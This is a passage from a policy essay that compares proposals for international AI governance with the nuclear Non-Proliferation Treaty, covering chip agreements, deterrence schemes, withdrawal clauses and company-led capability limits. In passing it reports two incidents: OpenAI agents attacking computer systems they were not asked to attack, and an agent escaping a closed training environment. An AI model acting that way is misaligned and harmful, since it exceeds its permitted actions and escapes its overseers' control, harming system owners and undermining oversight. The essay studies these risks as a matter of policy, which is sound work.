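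The agency would start by comparing companies' promises with their actions. Remote monitoring of chips would come later, followed by inspections of the largest data centres. Developers would pay for compliance, which Belfield expects to cost little compared with training a model.

The Agreement needs the active support of only a few suppliers, namely the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. This makes it practical, but most countries would acquire duties they had not negotiated. Belfield concedes that critics could accuse it, like the NPT, of creating an unfair divide, and he expects large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent it. He also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. He argues in defence that the American export controls of October 2022 were meant to cut China off from advanced chips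 altogether, whereas his scheme would at least offer it a way to regain access. But China, one of the two frontier states, would still be outside the inspections and would have strong reason to build its own chips.

Two other proposals from 2024 have a similar structure. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* takes its name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Under O'Keefe's proposal, as Hatz describes it, participating states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and together deny essential inputs to states that did not join.

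In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe an arrangement they call "NPT+". A few powers keep the technology and agree on norms for using it, while states that go without it receive economic compensation. Those states might also use advanced models through a controlled interface, which would let them query the models but not copy them.

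NPT+ demands little of leading states, which the proposal presents as an advantage. It finds no clear case of major powers agreeing to restrict a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The great powers gave up biological weapons, but they had nuclear weapons to fall back on. Leading states also dislike inspections, and NPT+ needs fewer of them because it tracks goods across borders, which is less intrusive than monitoring activity inside a country. They would also have less to fear from cheating, since the tenth state to acquire a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first.

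Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the leaders may neglect the system, sell to friendly states or ignore those states' violations. They also expect excluded states to object if the compensation is poor, and they see "probably no way to avoid a stratified international system". The scheme works only if countries can enjoy the benefits of AI without holding the dangerous inputs, and if the temptation to take risks falls as the technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say whether either condition will hold, and they do not commit to NPT+ over stricter alternatives.

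NPT+ keeps most of the NPT but drops the promise to disarm. Other states would accept the kind of restraint that Sagan wanted from non-nuclear states, but the leaders would not have to give up anything comparable. A little of his reasoning appears in the suggestion that the NPT made it easier for Washington and Moscow to limit their arsenals because they had fewer other nuclear powers to worry about. By analogy, limiting the number of AI powers might help the leaders restrain each other, but they would not be required to do so.

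The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is stricter with the leading states. The United States and China would head the coalition and accept limits on their own development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Members would deny access to states that stay outside the treaty, and would help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop those states from developing superintelligence.

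### Organising to limit the leaders

Non-frontier states could instead try to impose limits on the United States and China. This idea grew out of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that applied the logic of nuclear deterrence to rivalry between great powers. As Hatz explains, a state might not try to dominate the world through superintelligence if it knew that rivals could sabotage the data centres it would need.

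Multi-sovereign deterrence, a 2026 extension of this idea addressed to France, the United Kingdom and the EU, would give many more states the power to intervene. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few monitored sites and supervise frontier development there. A large enough minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off a dangerous project remotely. As a last resort, a state with the means could attack the site. Members would receive computing power in proportion to population and need, and would share the technologies that the supervised models produced.

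European governments would begin by forming a coalition open to others and using their combined position in the chip supply chain as leverage. They would also announce, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development would lead them to intervene.

The plan would give non-frontier states far more power than non-nuclear states have ever had under the NPT, which does not let them inspect an American warhead, let alone disable one. But European governments would have to threaten the United States while most of them still relied on it for protection. The plan turns to France and Britain partly because they have nuclear weapons, so two of the five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers would lead the states without frontier AI. Brazil and Egypt would probably not find that much fairer than the NPT.

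Anton Leicht doubts that non-frontier states can constrain the leading states at all. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) summarise his argument in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. He argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity, and that other states should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders.

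Some states are already organising in a milder way, by pooling computing resources and expertise so that they depend less on the leading states. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes these "compute coalitions" and cites the EU's plans and a Brazilian programme that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Such projects may improve a country's bargaining position, but they place no limits on what American or Chinese companies build.

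### Everyone at the table

On 6 and 7 July 2026 the United Nations held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI.

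A government that mainly wants access to AI has little reason to accept limits on it unless the agreement also provides access. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for guaranteed access for developing countries, but the meeting did not oblige anyone to provide it. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

The main result was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives and make their technical standards compatible. Costa Rica suggested reaching a basic level of compatibility by 2027. Chatham House says this could include shared terms and comparable incident reports, but that the process cannot bind the United States or China. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

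Meanwhile, both frontier states are building their own groups. By July, 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and minerals, and 29 countries had signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. A non-frontier state can therefore seek access from either leader without waiting for the UN.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) also favours a system centred on the UN. The report comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and several foreign universities. Under its proposal, countries would share responsibility according to their capacity, and the leading developers would be responsible for frontier models. This is close to the principle of differentiated responsibility that BASIC brought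 into the nuclear debate. But the report criticises export controls, on which the Secure Chips Agreement depends, as zero-sum thinking.

Stauffacher's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), published by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, offers a more detailed plan. It is modeled on banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the whole system and left most other rules to individual countries. For AI, a binding agreement would cover only extreme risks, such as loss of control over an advanced system or its misuse for biological attacks. States would cooperate voluntarily on testing and incident reports, and each would decide everything else for itself.

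The binding rules would apply to models trained with more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations that also showed abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. Stauffacher stresses that the same obligations would apply to American, Chinese, European and openly released models. But Schwab and colleagues put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, the nearest contenders in their sample, below 10²⁶. For now, the duties would therefore fall almost entirely on companies in the two frontier states, much as Article VI applies to all parties but demands most from a few.

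In return, non-frontier states would get shared regional computing centres and help adapting open models to their own languages and needs. Development banks and aid agencies would provide much of the money. Stauffacher treats the NPT's promise of peaceful technology as a model, but also as a warning, because many developing countries think the nuclear powers never properly kept it. He wants the access to be "real, funded, and early", since most countries will otherwise suspect the leaders of "pulling up the ladder behind them".

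Stauffacher's proposal is weakest on enforcement. He would have the UN's scientific panel review the threshold regularly, but he does not give it the job of inspecting compliance. Even the reviews could be awkward, because deciding which companies a treaty binds is a highly political question as well as a technical one. The panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations in their first report because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

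| Proposal | Who must limit what | Who inspects | Who pays | What non-frontier states receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Countries that want advanced chips must regulate large training runs | A new International AI Agency | Developers pay compliance costs | Advanced chips, if they comply |
| NPT+ | Excluded states forgo the most advanced AI; leaders follow norms of use | Mainly the leading powers, by tracking exports | Left open | Compensation and controlled use of advanced models |
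| Multi-sovereign deterrence | Every state stops frontier development outside the shared sites | An international organisation and its members | Left open | A share of computing power and the means to halt projects |
| UN Global Dialogue | No binding limits | Nobody; a scientific panel reviews evidence | Voluntary funding, still under discussion | A voice, and possible help with capacity |
| ICT4Peace's three layers | Developers of models above the threshold, wherever they are | No inspectorate; the UN panel reviews the threshold | Development banks, aid agencies and international funds | Open models, shared computing and funded participation |

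Sagan wanted every government to help pay for nuclear inspections, but the AI proposals contain more detail on benefits for non-frontier states than on who would fund the inspectors.

### What non-frontier states have adopted

Jurisdictions with no frontier AI developer have written many rules for AI, but few that bind the companies building the most capable models. Schwab and colleagues examined the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They looked at rules on general-purpose AI (models that can perform many tasks) in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

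Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 per cent of provisions were in binding law. Only the EU had binding rules in all four areas. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Only the EU and South Korea had binding rules in force requiring AI providers across the economy to assess such risks. Chile and Nigeria had only proposals, and South Africa had no relevant provisions after withdrawing its draft AI policy in April 2026.

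Many governments had made themselves responsible for assessing AI risk. Public authorities carried 46 per cent of the duties to assess risk, and none of these was specifically tied to the period before a model's release. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions required anyone to send the results to a named authority. Governments had also set up bodies to evaluate AI, but almost none of them could act on what they found.

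The survey's percentages do not describe all non-frontier states, because Schwab and colleagues chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately. They left out defence and national security, and they recorded what the rules require rather than whether anyone obeys them. They built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU rank first. They also did not study policies for obtaining computing power or training workers, which many of these governments care about more.

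Even so, the findings raise problems for most of the proposals. Multi-sovereign deterrence would require states to bind developers abroad, and states that have not done so at home are poorly placed for this. Schwab and colleagues expect middle powers to be more useful in building the testing and reporting systems around international agreements than in writing treaties that constrain the leading companies. The Secure Chips Agreement has a more immediate problem because one of the five suppliers it depends on is Japan, which has provisions in all four areas but no binding law in any of them. If the agency insisted on binding rules, Japan could be ineligible to buy chips that its own industry helps to make.

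## Whether Sagan's division of duties fits AI

The comparison below is new and does not come from Sagan or the AI writers it draws on. It covers five of the duties Sagan discusses: inspection of leading states as well as others, shared funding, research into verification, limits on sensitive facilities, and rules on withdrawal.

### Inspectors, money and research

Sagan wanted inspectors in the nuclear-weapon states' civilian plants mainly as a sign of equal treatment. The nearest AI counterpart is a proposal that Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, made in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check its training as well as its finished models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic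 to the plan. In November, he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with such evaluators.

The case for inspecting the leaders is stronger for AI than for nuclear power. The most dangerous AI systems are likely to appear first in the leaders' laboratories, whereas nobody expected to catch France diverting fuel from a power station. Amodei was alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack.

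So far, though, the inspections are voluntary and mostly American. In June President Trump told federal agencies to design a scheme under which developers could give the US government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). Neither this scheme nor Anthropic's arrangement gives Brazil or Kenya a right to know what the evaluators find.

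Sagan's argument that every country should help pay applies less well to AI. All countries benefit if nobody loses control of an advanced AI system, just as all benefit from nuclear inspections. But AI inspectors would spend most of their time at a few very large companies, whereas nuclear inspectors visit plants in many countries. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Belfield's plan to charge developers for compliance therefore makes more sense. Other governments still have reason to contribute something, because inspectors who depend on the companies for money may be lenient with them. A government that pays can also ask to see the results.

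Verification research is the duty that transfers most easily to AI. British and Norwegian officials had to practise on mock weapons, but AI researchers in a country without a frontier company can work on real models, since many that are one generation behind the leaders' are free to download (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). A Norwegian laboratory could develop its tests on those models before asking to try them on newer ones. Rivals also have some history of sharing safety technology. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, which are cryptographic locks that restrict access to nuclear weapons.

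### Data centres as sensitive facilities

A data centre large enough to train a leading model is AI's closest equivalent to an enrichment plant. Both need scarce equipment and bring a country nearer to a dangerous capability without breaking any rule. But inspectors can measure how highly a plant's uranium is enriched, while no such measurement separates a harmless data centre from a dangerous one. Klyman and Piliero gave the example of a system that helps scientists make new drugs and could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

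A country that gives up enrichment can buy reactor fuel abroad. A country without large data centres could similarly rent computing power, but much of its economy might then depend on foreign suppliers. Even if governments accepted that dependence, the size of a training run may become a worse guide to danger. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new AI laws largely assumed that bigger training runs produce more capable models. Companies were already turning to other methods of improving them, such as letting a model spend more computing time on reasoning before it answers.

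### Leaving an agreement

Sagan wanted to make it harder to leave the NPT, so that nuclear powers could disarm without fearing a sudden new rival. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how an AI agreement should end and who should be able to leave it early. Finke's hypothetical treaty, between China and the members of NATO, caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model.

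The treaty would run for five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to raise the cap. If the parties could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A party could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken roughly that long. If an outsider obtained enough chips to catch up and started building, a party could give notice and be free to respond by the time the outsider finished.

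Finke includes this exit largely because a capable state might stay outside the treaty, and would drop it if there were no such state. This is close to Sagan's view that leaders will bind themselves more firmly if they trust others not to overtake them. Some non-frontier states therefore have something to offer. If a country that could host very large data centres joined, the leaders would have one less reason to keep an exit.

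Sagan's remedies would work less well for AI, because he designed them for a small state that leaves a treaty in order to build a bomb. An AI treaty would be damaged most if the United States or China left, and either country could veto a penalty in the Security Council. A "return to sender" clause might recover chips, but it could not recover trained models, which a country can easily copy.

Finke expects great powers without a technical means of stopping one another to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation did not keep the United States in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it left in 2002. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, bound its parties for about 14 years before any of them could leave. Finke considers it a relative success, although several parties broke its spirit or its terms before Japan gave notice that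 it would leave.

### What the leaders have promised

Sagan could appeal to a promise that the nuclear-weapon states had already made in Article VI. The nearest equivalent in AI comes from a company, OpenAI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits and could loosen them as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier company should be willing to say the same.

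Like Article VI, this is a broad commitment without a timetable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. But Article VI is a promise to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons, while OpenAI's limits would rise over time.

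The larger difference is that no other country is party to OpenAI's proposal. Sagan judged American good faith by what the other parties to the NPT could justifiably expect after giving up nuclear weapons. Kenya, for example, has given OpenAI nothing in return for the proposal, and its government would have no agreement to cite if OpenAI dropped it.

Another difficulty is how to measure the limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among five equally likely options. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic, published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that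 perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

Companies train models in two stages, and perplexity measures only the result of the first. A model first learns to predict text, and then reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thought the limit would push companies to do so.

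Negotiators over nuclear arms could at least count warheads, whereas a cap on perplexity would miss some of the progress in AI. Ivanov estimated how much in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov thought far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

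Karpf questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, and observed that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A rule that slows everyone equally would preserve the company's lead. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

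Governments have taken some steps too. GCSP reports that in May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Amodei also mentions a hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents, and a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that favoured steps like his embedded evaluators. The protocol resembles the NPT's ban on spreading nuclear weapons more than Article VI, since it is meant to restrain others. A hotline would help in a crisis, but a government can report accidents without slowing AI development.

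### Whether restraint elsewhere helps the leaders stop

Sagan argued that nuclear powers would be more willing to disarm if other states limited their own capability. Such limits matter mostly at the end of nuclear disarmament, but they would matter from the start with AI because the leader's advantage is small. Finke puts American models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a leader that stopped could lose its advantage within a year. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed training environment.

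The United States' most important rival, however, is China, which is itself a frontier state. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Restraint by Kenya would not change his mind, but restraint by chip suppliers, or by countries rich enough to host huge data centres, might. Sagan's argument therefore supports heavy duties for a handful of non-frontier states and very light ones for the rest.

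AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that even those states could not do much. Nuclear controls work as an export cartel, which needs to control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. For nuclear weapons, that is plutonium and enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them into China. Export controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to make their own chips, and better algorithms let developers get more out of fewer chips. The finished model is software, which companies have good commercial reasons to spread.

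AI's usefulness strengthens the argument. If free models slightly behind the best are good enough for most businesses and armed forces, a country loses little without the best chips, so the cartel has little to threaten it with. Governments accepted nuclear controls after seeing what the bomb could do. AI has uses in almost every industry, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI Frontiers concludes that time spent on an "IAEA for AI" would be better spent on standards and existing regulators, with bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization as models.

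This argument is persuasive about keeping AI in general from spreading, but less persuasive against an agreement that only tries to slow the most capable developers, because such an agreement needs the controls to work for only a few years. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls gain time. Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make AI systems more reliable. The chokepoints in the chip supply that the Secure Chips Agreement relies on may last that long, even with some smuggling. Existing regulators would not replace such an agreement. An aviation authority can assess an autopilot, but it has no responsibility for a swarm of agents that breaks into other people's computers.

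The ease of copying does weaken Sagan's argument in another way. When a company publishes a model, people in every country can download it the same day, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove its safeguards. Restraint by other states cannot undo this, so the duty to think hard before publishing has to fall on whoever trains the model.

### Sorting states into two classes

The NPT divides states by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. AI Frontiers objects that AI has no such dividing line, because even a crude, old bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Superintelligence might one day give its first developer a lasting advantage, but AI Frontiers considers the concept ambiguous and unproven. AI also differs in that private companies hold most of the capability. According to Klyman and Piliero,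 companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two.

Governments have started to get around the first problem by classifying models instead of countries. GCSP reports that South Korea and China both use a training run of roughly 10²⁶ calculations as a reference point for the most advanced systems, and that a draft bill in the US Congress would set a comparable threshold. Any such number is somewhat arbitrary, as was the NPT's cutoff date of 1 January 1967, but countries can move across a training threshold, so none would hold a privileged status permanently. If a French company trained a large enough model, for example, France would acquire a leader's duties. Adding tests of what a model can do would help with Caputo's worry that training size is becoming a poor guide.

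For the second problem, Klyman and Piliero point to the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would make the US government answerable to other governments for OpenAI's conduct. It would also make a company's promise more like a state's commitment under Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Classifying models still leaves out the suppliers of the chips used to train them. As AI Frontiers explains, the most advanced chips come mainly from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A rule based only on who trains large models would give the Netherlands the same duties as the Maldives, which supplies neither chips nor the machines to make them.

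### Three countries and three rules

There are at least three ways to decide what each country owes. One is Dhanapala's "polluter pays" rule, under which countries that contribute more to the danger owe more. Another is that the countries most able to help owe the most. Sagan's argument about paying for inspections suggests a third, under which countries owe something because they benefit. The rules give different answers for the United States, the Netherlands and the Maldives.

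| Country | Contribution to the risk | Capacity to help | Benefit received |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Accepts limits and inspection first, and pays most | Regulates its companies and opens their laboratories to inspectors | Pays the largest share |
| Netherlands | Owes little if only developers count, much more if suppliers do | Sells chip-making machines only to buyers that follow the rules | Pays a modest share, or more if ASML's profits count |
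| Maldives | Owes almost nothing | Offers political support and reports incidents | Pays a small share |

The United States has the heaviest duties under all three rules, so governments don't need to settle which rule is fairest before asking it to act.

Sagan's rule makes the most difference in principle for the Maldives, because it would pay something towards a danger it did nothing to create. The sum could be very small. Suppose the three countries split a $100 million inspection bill by population, on the theory that every person benefits equally from avoiding a disaster. The United States would pay about $95 million, the Netherlands about $5 million and the Maldives less than $150,000. If they split the bill by commercial gains from AI instead, the Maldives would pay even less.

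The Dutch case is harder. The Netherlands could help most by making sales of ASML's machines conditional on good behaviour, but only the capacity rule clearly requires it to. The cost would fall on a country that trains no frontier models. Zaluar made a similar complaint about enrichment, denying that a measure becomes a duty simply because it would help the nuclear powers disarm. The Dutch government could reasonably ask for something in return, such as compensation for lost sales or a say in how inspectors treat American companies. It would have more leverage than Brazil had, because TSMC cannot buy these machines from anyone else.
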